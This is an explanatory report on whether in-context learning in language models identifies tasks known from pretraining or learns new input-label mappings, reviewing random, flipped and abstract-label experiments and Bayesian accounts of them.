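# Does in-context learning learn? Recognising a known task versus learning a new one

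## What in-context learning is and how changing the labels tests it

In-context learning occurs when worked examples in a language model's prompt improve its performance on a task without changing its weights. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether this counts as learning. Some hold that the examples teach the model something new, while others hold that they only indicate which of the many tasks it learned in training the user wants. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the labels on the examples and observe the effect on the model's answers.

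A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It computes those probabilities using its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set by training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Nobody marks which tasks the text contains, but web text includes film reviews with verdicts, sentences beside their translations, and quizzes with answers. A model that predicts such text well has learned a good deal about how to judge reviews, translate and answer questions.

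A user gets a pretrained model to do something by writing a prompt. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this contextual generation, in which the model generates the next token from its probabilities given the prompt as context. A prompt can contain demonstrations, each made of an input and its label, such as a film review and the word "positive". A new input with no label follows the last demonstration, and the text the model generates next is its answer. A model that answers without demonstrations is working zero-shot.

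Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. At the time, pretrained models were usually fitted to a task by fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put demonstrations in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, because about that many fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once. They described pretraining as an outer loop that changes the weights over a great many documents. They used "in-context learning" to mean an inner loop, which runs while the model processes a single sequence and leaves the weights unchanged.

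Brown and colleagues explained in a footnote that their terms, including "learning", were meant to stay agnostic on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch as it reads the prompt or recognises patterns from its training. Later they listed this uncertainty as a limitation and described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the model has seen demonstrations just like those in the prompt during training. Further along, the task is familiar but its format is new, or the prompt calls for a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the other end, the model learns an entirely new skill. Brown and colleagues suspected that the answer varies by task. They reasoned that translation must be learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words and defining nonsense words seemed good candidates for learning from the prompt. Five years later, de Wynter (2025) returned to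 the question in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*

In-context learning can also be defined more or less broadly. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) counts any case in which earlier context non-trivially improves later predictions. That includes following instructions, playing a role and even working out which noun a pronoun refers to, so labelled demonstrations are a rather narrow subset. The dispute over recognising and learning has mostly concerned this subset, probably because an experimenter can change the label in a demonstration while leaving the rest alone. "In-context learning" has the narrow sense here.

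### Task recognition and task learning

Suppose a prompt holds a dozen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and the model then classifies new reviews better than it did zero-shot. The demonstrations could have helped in more than one way. Reviews followed by sentiment words are common in web text, so the model may simply recognise a familiar task and answer from its prior, meaning what it already expects about that task from training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call this task recognition in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Or the model may work out from the demonstrations which kind of review goes with which label, and apply that rule to the new review. This rule is the input-label mapping, and Pan and colleagues use the term task learning for learning a new one.

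They also state a formal condition for a model that only recognises tasks. Write x₁ to x_K for the inputs of the K demonstrations, y₁ to y_K for their labels, and x_test for the new input. Write p_θ(y | …) for the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the label y, given whatever stands to the right of the bar. Under task recognition alone:

```
p_θ( y | x_test, {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)} )
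    =  p_θ( y | x_test, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K} )
```

On the left-hand side, the model has the demonstrations as input-label pairs. On the right-hand side, it has the same inputs and labels, but no information about which label belongs to which input. If the two sides are equal, the pairing doesn't affect the prediction, so shuffling the labels among the reviews would not change the model's answer for the new review or its confidence in that answer.

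The demonstrations can still help such a model. The reviews show that the subject is films, and the labels show that the answer should be "positive" or "negative" rather than a number of stars. A model that performed poorly zero-shot could improve a lot from that information alone. The condition is also an idealisation, because a real model reads its prompt in order, so shuffling the labels might slightly change its probabilities for reasons unrelated to the mapping.

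Pan and colleagues define task learning only in words. The model's answers have to follow the mapping in the prompt, even if that mapping never appeared in training. Violating the equation is not enough, because a model whose answers became erratic whenever the labels were wrong would also violate it. Its answers would depend on how inputs and labels were paired, but it would not have learned a mapping.

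Some later work uses the terms differently. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, restrict task recognition to identifying the set of candidate labels, and count choosing the right label as task learning. This report uses Pan and colleagues' wider sense, in which recognition also covers answering from the prior. If a model labels "The cast is superb" as positive purely from its pretraining, that is only recognition in the wider sense, whereas the narrower definition would count the choice of "positive" as task learning.

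### One prompt with four sets of labels

With correct labels, recognition and learning lead to the same answers, so accuracy doesn't show which one a model is using. Researchers therefore change the labels so that the two lead to different answers. The table shows an invented prompt with four demonstrations and one new review. In the prompt itself, "Sentiment:" follows every review, but only the demonstrations have a label after it.

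| | Gold | Random | Flipped | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, funny film." | positive | positive | negative | bar |
| "I left after an hour." | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| "The cast is superb." | positive | negative | negative | bar |
| "Dull from start to finish." | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| **New review:** "I would gladly see it again." | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Answer that fits the pairs | positive | no rule to follow | negative | bar |
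| Answer that counts as correct | positive | positive | positive | bar |

Gold labels are the correct ones, and both processes can contribute when the prompt contains them.

Random labels usually follow no consistent rule. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) draws each label from the task's own label set with equal probability, so in a two-class task about half are correct by chance. The rest of the prompt is unchanged, and the labels are still words like "positive" and "negative", so the accuracy of a model that only recognises the task should barely change. Short prompts can still contain a perfect rule by chance. In a two-class task with four demonstrations, the random labels all match the gold labels one time in 16 and are all reversed one time in 16, so one in eight prompts contains a perfect rule. With 16 demonstrations, the figure is one in 32,768.

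Flipped labels follow a consistent rule, the reverse of the true one. In the example, the gold and flipped columns each contain two positives and two negatives, so the two prompts have the same inputs and the same set of labels and differ only in how these are paired. By the formal condition, a model that only recognises tasks must then give the same answer to both prompts.

Papers score this test differently. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and Zhou, 2023) flips the labels in the demonstrations but leaves the test answers unflipped, so a model that follows the prompt gets a low score. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also flips the test answers, so a model that follows the prompt gets a high score. For a two-class task, one accuracy is 100% minus the other. The scores below all use unflipped test answers.

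Abstract labels have no meaning for the task, but the prompt uses them consistently. Wei and Zhou use "foo" and "bar", and Pan and colleagues use numbers, letters or symbols. The model cannot get the answer from its prior alone, because nothing in pretraining connects a glowing review with "bar". Pan and colleagues also remove wording that would reveal the task from the template, so "Sentiment:" becomes something like "Label:". They found that even abstract labels can carry associations from pretraining ("0" leans towards negative), so they draw a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt.

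### What each kind of model would score

An invented example shows how to read the results. A task has two equally common classes, and every model reaches 90% accuracy under gold labels. In every condition, the model must choose one of the two labels in use, so blind guessing scores 50%.

| Invented model | Gold | Random | Flipped | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure recogniser | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
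| Pure learner | 90% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Each on half the items | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% |

The pure recogniser identifies the task as sentiment classification and answers from its prior, which is right nine times in ten. Random or flipped labels don't change its answers. Under abstract labels, its prior still separates good reviews from bad ones, but it doesn't use the pairs, so it has to guess whether good reviews are "foo" or "bar".

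The pure learner takes its rule from the example pairs and applies it correctly to 90% of the reviews. It scores as well with abstract labels as with gold ones. Random labels give it no rule to learn, so it scores at chance. With flipped labels, it learns the reversed rule and applies it correctly to 90% of the reviews, which it therefore gets wrong. It misapplies the rule to the other 10%, and because there are only two classes, it gives the true answer for those and scores 10%.

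The last row of the table averages the other two. More generally, if a model handles a share *s* of the items by learning and the rest by recognition, it scores 90 under gold labels regardless of *s*, 90 − 40*s* under random labels, 90 − 80*s* under flipped labels and 50 + 40*s* under abstract labels. For the same amount of learning, flipped labels lower the score twice as much as random labels do, so they are the more sensitive test.

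Flipped-label scores are also easy to misread. The mixed model scores 50% because it systematically follows its prior on half the reviews and the reversed rule on the other half. A model that was confused by the contradictory labels and guessed at random on every review would also score 50%. Other scores are ambiguous in the same way. A score of 70% could come from a model that follows the reversed rule on a quarter of the reviews, or from one that has learned nothing and guesses at random on half of them.

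The abstract-label score helps a little to distinguish an even mixture from guessing. An even mixture should reach 70% there, so a result near 50% would be evidence against it. A result of 70% would still not prove the mixture, because a model that is confused only when labels contradict its prior might also score 70% on abstract labels. The probabilities behind the individual answers are more informative. A model that is guessing should give each label a probability near 50% on every review, whereas a mixed model could be confident on all of them while following its prior on some and the prompt on others. Flipped-label scores well below 50% are easier to interpret, because guessing does not push accuracy below chance, apart from sampling noise. A model that scores 20% or 30% must therefore be following the reversed mapping on a good share of the items.

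## The case that demonstrations only identify a known task

The recognition view rests on the idea that a handful of demonstrations can teach a model very little. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) used French-to-English translation as an example. A few dozen translated sentences contain only a small part of French vocabulary and grammar, so nearly all the knowledge GPT-3 uses must already be in its weights. They argued that the main function of demonstrations is "task location", which means picking out one task from the many that the model learned in pretraining.

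If demonstrations only identify a known task, a clear prompt without them should work about as well. Reynolds and McDonell compared prompts by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. With the prompt format from the original GPT-3 paper, a model called Curie (probably the version with 13 billion weights) scored 18.7 without demonstrations and 27.9 with ten. They then tried a bare prompt with "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it. Curie scored 33.3 without demonstrations and 33.4 with ten, so demonstrations added almost nothing once the prompt made the task clear.

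This is a single task, and one that favours the argument, since nobody expects a model to learn French from a prompt. The results were also mixed. On a smaller model, the bare prompt scored 23.5 zero-shot, below the 25.1 for the original format with ten demonstrations. Brown and colleagues had reported 38.3 for their 13-billion-weight model with 64 demonstrations, which is higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell obtained. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't rerun that test because they had limited access to the models. They noticed that in many zero-shot failures the model didn't translate at all, but wrote another French sentence or a row of underscores. They suspected that without these failures the scores for 0 and 64 demonstrations would be much closer, but they didn't check.

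### Recognition as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They assume that a hidden "concept" governs how each pretraining document runs. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. The same inference can work on a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", even though no ordinary biography looks like that. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

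```
p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of
                     p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)
```

Suppose a model has only two concepts of what follows a film review, a verdict or the film's genre. Its prior probability is 0.2 for verdict and 0.8 for genre, and the reviews are equally likely under both. Under the verdict concept, the correct word ("positive" or "negative") follows a review with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. Under the genre concept, each of these words has probability 0.01.

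A demonstration with the correct label multiplies the odds in favour of the verdict concept by 0.9/0.01, or 90. A demonstration with the wrong label also raises them, by a factor of 0.1/0.01, or 10, because even a wrong verdict is far more likely in a list of verdicts than in a list of genres. After one right and one wrong label, the odds have gone from 1:4 to 225:1, which gives the verdict concept a probability of 99.6%. The probability of "positive" after a new, favourable review rises from 0.19 zero-shot to 0.90, which is about the best prediction the model's prior allows, even though half the labels in the demonstrations were wrong.

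Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, predictions become as accurate as possible as more demonstrations are added, if the prompt's concept is distinct enough from the others. They also showed that error falls as each demonstration gets longer, because the inputs also carry evidence about the concept. They trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts.

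The recognition view predicts that failure, because no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a concept whose prior is zero. But the failure is weak evidence about large language models. Training a small network on only five concepts puts little pressure on it to develop a general way of learning new ones, and web text is far more varied.

### The random-label experiments

The main experimental support came from Min and colleagues in 2022. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, with two inference methods each, for a total of 12 setups. Direct inference picks the label that is most probable given the input, while channel inference picks the label that makes the input most probable. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. To save resources, they ran the two largest models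 on only six of the datasets.

Replacing gold labels with random ones lowered average scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all setups. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Demonstrations with random labels usually still scored well above zero-shot prompts. Some of the loss probably had nothing to do with the pairing of inputs and labels. When Min and colleagues drew the random labels in the same proportions as in the real data, the drop for one model, GPT-J with channel inference, shrank from 5.0 points to 3.5.

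They also made every label wrong on a smaller group of nine datasets. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in using demonstrations, kept 92% of the gain from demonstrations in classification and 100% in multiple choice. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and no such extra training, kept 97% in multiple choice. Its classification score fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above its zero-shot level.

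If the pairing contributes so little, something else in the demonstrations must account for the gain. Min and colleagues removed other features one at a time to find it.

| Change to demonstrations that already have random labels | Further effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the inputs with random sentences from news text | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four setups |
| Replace the label words with random English words | 5 to 16 points lower with direct inference, 0 to 2 with channel |
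| Keep only the inputs, or only the labels | Close to zero-shot, or worse |

A model that only recognises tasks would behave much like this, since it needs the inputs and the label words to identify the task. Alternating inputs and labels also prompts the model to continue the pattern. Channel inference hardly needs the label words because it never has to generate a label. The format alone could preserve much of the benefit of demonstrations. With direct inference, MetaICL kept 95% of its classification gain when the demonstrations were random news sentences followed by random labels from the task's set.

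Min and colleagues saw their results as support for Reynolds and McDonell, although they still thought demonstrations were the clearest way to specify a task. They concluded that the models had not learned a new task in the strict sense of capturing the input-label mapping. Their results give some reasons for caution. In classification, several of the direct setups did no better than random guessing on many datasets, and bad labels can do little to lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing. The averages also obscure some large drops, such as one of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news.

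### The reply: labels matter on some datasets

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied those exceptions in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (which Min and colleagues cite under Kim's name). They used 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, and proposed two measures of how much correct labels matter.

Sensitivity is the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy as the percentage of correct labels goes up. The ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER, is the share of the gain from demonstrations that disappears when the labels become random:

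```
GLER = (gold accuracy − random-label accuracy) / (gold accuracy − zero-shot accuracy)
```

Their results for TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the kind of answer they ask for, allow a calculation of both. GPT-J's accuracy was 17.9% with no correct labels, then 30.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 49.2% as the share of correct labels rose in steps of 25%. The fitted slope is 0.32, so each additional 1% of correct labels goes with about a third of a point of accuracy. The average across all 17 datasets was similar, at 0.309. With random labels GPT-J scored 28.08%, and zero-shot it scored 21.60%, which gives

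```
GLER = (49.24 − 28.08) / (49.24 − 21.60) = 21.16 / 27.64 ≈ 0.77
```

About three quarters of the gain on TREC therefore depended on correct labels. A model that only recognised the task would have a GLER of 0. Yoo and colleagues also shuffled the gold labels among the demonstrations, almost exactly as in Pan and colleagues' formal condition for task recognition. GPT-J's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 30.4%, so the model did not rely on recognition alone.

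GLER can differ greatly between two models on the same task. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, GPT-NeoX scored 88.3% with gold labels, 84.9% with random labels and 74.5% zero-shot. Its GLER is 0.24, close to what Min and colleagues' results would suggest. GPT-J scored 90.3% with gold labels, 53.6% with random labels and 75.5% zero-shot. Its raw ratio is about 2.5, which Yoo and colleagues cap at 1. For GPT-J, demonstrations with random labels were worse than no demonstrations, even though sentiment classification is about as familiar as a task could be from pretraining.

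Yoo and colleagues' most dramatic example is less convincing. Their introduction describes a gap as large as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels for GPT-J on a hate-speech dataset, but their full results show a gap of 67 points, from 80.5% down to 14.0%. GPT-J did better than it had with correctly paired labels both zero-shot (89.5%, apparently by giving the most common answer every time) and with the gold labels shuffled (87.7%). Making every label wrong removes the most common answer from most of the demonstrations, and that change in the mix of labels probably caused much of the drop.

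Yoo and colleagues also suspected this and repeated the test with balanced labels on the datasets with uneven classes. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, so the mix of labels can't explain all of it.

The choice of method explains part of the disagreement. Channel inference, which Min and colleagues used for their classification tests with varying shares of correct labels, lowered sensitivity to labels on average. More detailed task descriptions in the prompt also lowered it. On the datasets where sensitivity was below 0.1, the models could barely do the task, so some of the apparent insensitivity to labels was a floor effect rather than evidence that the models recognised the task.

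### Tests on newer models

Recent tests on small open models show larger losses from random labels than Min and colleagues found. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave three models of 1 to 8 billion weights a four-way task with the labels dog, cat, bird and fish. Accuracy was 78% to 92% with balanced, correct labels and 45% to 73% with random ones. Llama-3.2-1B lost only 5 points, but Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model and the largest of the three, fell from 92% to 45%. Liu describes the random-label test as a replication of Min and colleagues, but a 47-point loss is not marginal. Some of the loss may come from the label set, because when eight labels are drawn independently from four, the correct one is missing from about one prompt in ten.

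The label set had a very strong effect in Liu's other tests. When all eight demonstrations had the same wrong label, accuracy on the four-way task fell to 0%. When the labels were mixed nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu considers this inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' account, since nonsense labels match no concept from pretraining and the models should therefore go back to the sensible answer. That conclusion seems premature, because web text contains many lists whose answers come from a small fixed set, and a model could well have a concept for "reuse the labels above". The finding fits the ablations of Min and colleagues, in which the label words mattered a good deal under direct inference.

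Other recent work changes the labels systematically, which gives a model a rule it could follow. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B classify reports of political violence, using prompts with written definitions of the categories and 20 similar reports as demonstrations. Swapping two category labels in the demonstrations cut the model's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.81 to 0.43, although the definitions were still correct. *Learn to Select* (2025) also reports substantial effects from reversed labels and from arbitrary symbols, though reversal had less effect on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences. By contrast, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot flip their labels.

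### What indifference to random labels can show

A model may still be able to learn from the pairs even where random labels don't hurt its performance. Random labels contain no consistent rule to learn in place of the prior, so a model capable of learning might reasonably ignore them.

The earlier calculation can make this precise if we add a third concept, reversed verdicts, under which the wrong verdict word has probability 0.9 and the right one 0.1. We assume the prior makes this concept a million times less likely than ordinary verdicts. Each wrong label then multiplies the odds of reversed over ordinary verdicts by 9, and each right label divides them by 9. With 16 random labels, about eight are wrong and eight are right, so their effects roughly cancel and ordinary verdicts remain far more likely. Reversal becomes the more likely concept only if at least 12 of the 16 labels are wrong,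 which happens in 3.8% of prompts. In those prompts the learner's accuracy drops from 90% to 10%, which lowers its average accuracy over all prompts by about 3 percentage points.

That is within the range of 0 to 5 points that Min and colleagues reported. Yet this learner would switch to a reversed mapping after seven demonstrations with consistently flipped labels, since 9⁷ is about 4.8 million. It differs from the pure learner described earlier, which scored 50% under random labels, only because it has a strong prior. A small drop under random labels therefore shows that correct labels were often unnecessary for the tasks and models tested. It doesn't show whether a model never uses the pairs or uses them when they point consistently in one direction.

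The all-wrong condition, in which every demonstration has an incorrect label, comes closer to separating task recognition from task learning. Three of the five classification datasets that Min and colleagues used have only two classes, so making every label wrong flips the labels. Across all five datasets, MetaICL's average performance barely changed, while GPT-J's fell by nearly 10 points. Neither model is large by later standards, and Wei, Zhou and colleagues found that model size makes a considerable difference when labels are flipped.

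## The case that large models learn new mappings

Wei and Zhou ran the flipped-label test on five families of models. PaLM is a Google series with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and Flan-PaLM is the same series after instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions). The other three families, all from OpenAI, were GPT-3, InstructGPT (tuned to follow instructions) and Codex (trained on code). Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, so a two-class task had 32, twice as many as Min and colleagues used.

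Wei and Zhou flipped every label in the demonstrations for six two-class tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and duplicate questions. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5%. Guessing would have given about 50%, and reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. If the model answered every item either from its prior or from the reversed rule, it must have used the reversed rule on about 84% of them. PaLM models scored as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models, including davinci with 175 billion weights, fell only to about chance.

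Wei and Zhou concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges as models get larger. Only the PaLM results isolate the effect of size, because the three PaLM models share their training data and method. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models and had trained them differently from GPT-3, so the difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 could come from training rather than size.

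The effect of instruction tuning is also unclear. Flan-PaLM did not go below chance on flipped labels at any size, although PaLM did. But text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, and its predictions flipped strongly, so the kind of tuning may matter. Flan-PaLM's training tasks used ordinary label words, so it was trained to take words like "positive" in their usual sense. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels. This training included no flipped labels, but it restored the ability to follow them, which instruction tuning had weakened.

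### Learning abstract labels

Wei and Zhou also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost a lot of accuracy and large ones lost little, but the size a model needed to do well depended on the task. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models were near chance and the 540-billion-weight model was well above chance. On a hate-speech dataset, accuracy jumped between 8 and 62 billion weights. On sentiment, even small models could beat chance. Instruction tuning helped with the replaced labels, and Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points, but it made the PaLM models worse at following flipped labels.

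A sentiment classifier given abstract labels can still use most of its prior knowledge, since it only has to identify which symbol marks positive reviews. Wei and Zhou tried a task where such knowledge is much less useful. Each input was a list of 16 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and the label depended on whether a weighted sum of the numbers was above or below a threshold. The prompt did not include the weights or the threshold.

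With 32 demonstrations, the largest Codex model beat chance by 19 points, while the smaller ones beat it by 9 at most. The test had 100 items, so the standard error of a guesser's score is 5 points. Luck could fairly easily produce a 9-point lead but is unlikely to produce a 19-point one. The largest model's accuracy was still only about 69%, though even an ideal learner would make some mistakes with so few examples in 16 dimensions.

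Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern on 16 classification datasets. They tested GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT families, using models from 350 million to 175 billion weights and up to 32 demonstrations. When the labels were random, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations, so recognising a task doesn't seem to need a large model.

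Accuracy with abstract labels rose with model size and the number of demonstrations. Small models scored about the same however many demonstrations they had, but davinci and the largest OPT model matched their gold-label accuracy with only 16 demonstrations. The largest LLaMA model also improved but stayed slightly below its gold-label accuracy. Gains were smaller on inference tasks like RTE than on sentiment, probably because inference is harder and models rely more on familiar wording for it.

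Liu's finding that models reuse whatever labels a prompt contains does not explain above-chance scores in these results. Pan and colleagues assigned the symbols to the classes afresh for every prompt, so a model that answered "foo" or "bar" simply because those words came after the earlier reviews would score at chance. To do better, a model has to use the way the prompt pairs reviews with symbols.

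### Why flipped labels are harder than abstract ones

GPT-3 davinci learned abstract labels in Pan and colleagues' tests but did not follow flipped labels in Wei and Zhou's. The datasets differed, but a more basic reason is that flipped labels require the model to override a prior favouring the opposite mapping as well as learn the one in the prompt. With abstract labels, the model has no strong prior about which symbol means "good".

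In the previous section's Bayesian calculation, each demonstration multiplied the odds by 9, and a reversed mapping needed seven demonstrations to become the more likely one. But if the label is instead "foo", which is equally likely to mean good or bad at the outset, two demonstrations raise the odds of the correct assignment to 81:1.

That still doesn't explain davinci, which had 32 flipped demonstrations. At full weight, these would multiply the odds by 9³², or about 3 × 10³⁰, enough to overcome almost any prior. Real models seem to give extra demonstrations less and less weight. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula in which evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations N:

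```
log odds of the new mapping = log prior odds + b × N^(1 − α)
```

Here *b* is the weight of the first demonstration, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights of later ones decline. They fitted the formula mainly to prompts that train a model to answer personality questions in character, and on these it closely predicted the model's probabilities.

Suppose *b* is the logarithm of 9, as in the earlier calculation, and α is 0.5 (an invented value). Two demonstrations with abstract labels now give odds of 22:1, which is lower than the earlier 81:1 but still high. After 32 flipped demonstrations, however, the odds for the reversed mapping are only 1:4, and it becomes the more likely mapping only at the 40th demonstration. Such a model would learn "foo" and "bar" almost immediately but still fail Wei and Zhou's flipped-label test.

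### Why Min and colleagues saw so little effect

These findings are compatible with Min and colleagues' report that random labels had little effect. Most of their models were small by comparison, with only GPT-3 above 20 billion weights, and they used 16 demonstrations. Pan and colleagues also found little difference between gold and random labels for small models with eight demonstrations. The gap widened with larger models and longer prompts, because gold-label accuracy rose while random-label accuracy did not. Wei and Zhou consider their results consistent with those of Min and colleagues for models up to davinci.

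The type of test also matters, because flipped and abstract labels give a model a consistent rule to learn and random labels do not.

Measuring only accuracy can also hide the effect of random labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test on LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. They recorded log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct label. This can fall a long way without changing accuracy, as long as the correct label remains the most probable one. For LLaMA-2-70B on SST-2, random labels lowered the average log likelihood by 0.51, so the probability of the correct label was typically about 40% lower. Wherever demonstrations with correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made the predictions worse, and the effect grew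 as prompts got longer.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a theory of why larger models might react more to noisy labels. They analyse a very simple network with one attention layer (the component that combines information from different parts of a prompt), trained to fit straight-line relationships. The inputs vary along *d* directions, ordered from the largest variance λ₁ to the smallest λ_d, and a network of "size" *r* can use only *r* of them. If each training prompt has N demonstrations, the best such network gives direction *i* the weight

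```
v_i = N / ((N + 1)λ_i + λ_1 + … + λ_d)    if i ≤ r
v_i = 0                                   if i > r
```

A small network therefore uses only the directions along which the inputs vary most, which excludes any noise in the others. A larger network uses more directions and picks up more of the noise.

This might help explain why random labels hurt larger models more, but it doesn't explain why those models can follow flipped labels. In Shi and colleagues' setup, every rule is exactly as likely in training as its reverse, so the network has no prior to override.

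### Models only partly override their priors

Kossen and colleagues give some of the best evidence that models can learn a new mapping. They tested whether models could identify who had written each of a set of private messages between two of the paper's authors. The messages could not have been in the training data. A model may well have learned in training how writing styles generally differ, but it could learn which style belonged to whom only from the prompt. All the models except one small instruction-tuned Falcon did better than chance, and larger models were more accurate.

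Kossen and colleagues' flipped-label results were more mixed. Models followed the reversed mapping more often than chance, including some with only 7 billion weights, which contradicts Wei and Zhou's claim that small models don't change their predictions. But their predictions were still much less certain than with correct labels. Kossen and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and higher when the probability is spread across several. On a four-way news task, flipped labels raised LLaMA-2-70B's entropy by 1.00 (the maximum possible entropy is 1.39). On SST-2 the increase was only 0.17. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but made no difference once the prompt held enough demonstrations.

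Certainty levelled off as prompts got longer, and Kossen and colleagues concluded that what a model learns in pretraining has a lasting effect that demonstrations can't overcome. That conclusion seems too strong, because they could only test up to the models' input limits, and Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts a curve that rises more and more slowly and could look flat over such a range. The results do show that these models hadn't fully overridden their priors when the prompt was full.

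Kossen and colleagues also found that the order of the demonstrations matters. Some prompts began with correct labels and switched to flipped ones halfway, some did the reverse, and others alternated. All three kinds contained equal numbers of correct and flipped labels by the end, so a learner that weighed its data equally, as a standard statistical method does, would make the same predictions after each. Instead, the models favoured whichever mapping they had seen most recently. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because later information in ordinary text often corrects what came before, and giving it more weight should help a model predict text.

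### Small models with few demonstrations

The most sceptical recent result comes from Krishna Kumar, who argues in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that small models can't learn flipped labels at all. He tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, using up to eight demonstrations. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models on SST-2.

| Model | Gold, 8 demos | Flipped, 1 demo | Flipped, 2 | Flipped, 4 | Flipped, 8 |
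|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

Krishna Kumar's main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label in the prompt, which is impossible because the two labels always differ. A model that followed the reversed mapping perfectly would also score zero, so the measure can't show whether a model has learned it.

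The accuracies are more informative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended at 47.4%, which could reflect confusion or a mixture of the two mappings. The base version, without instruction tuning, ended at 37.4%, so it gave the flipped answer 62.6% of the time. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, the base version's accuracy fell from 77.2% zero-shot to 41.1%. Its fall to 34.6% on a hate-speech dataset is weaker evidence, because it was already at 40.5% zero-shot.

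The base model's results are hard to explain by size alone. It has 8 billion weights and fell below chance after eight demonstrations, whereas davinci, with 175 billion, was still near chance after 32. The comparison is rough, since one score comes from a single dataset and the other is an average over six. Still, the amount or quality of training probably matters as well as the number of weights. Gemma-3-4B-IT, also a recent model, barely reacted to the flipped labels.

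The prompts also made flipping harder than necessary. Each one kept its ordinary instruction, such as to classify the sentiment of a review as POS or NEG, even when the demonstrations contradicted it. A model that kept giving the true answer may have been following the instruction. This could partly explain why the instruction-tuned Llama flipped less than the base one.

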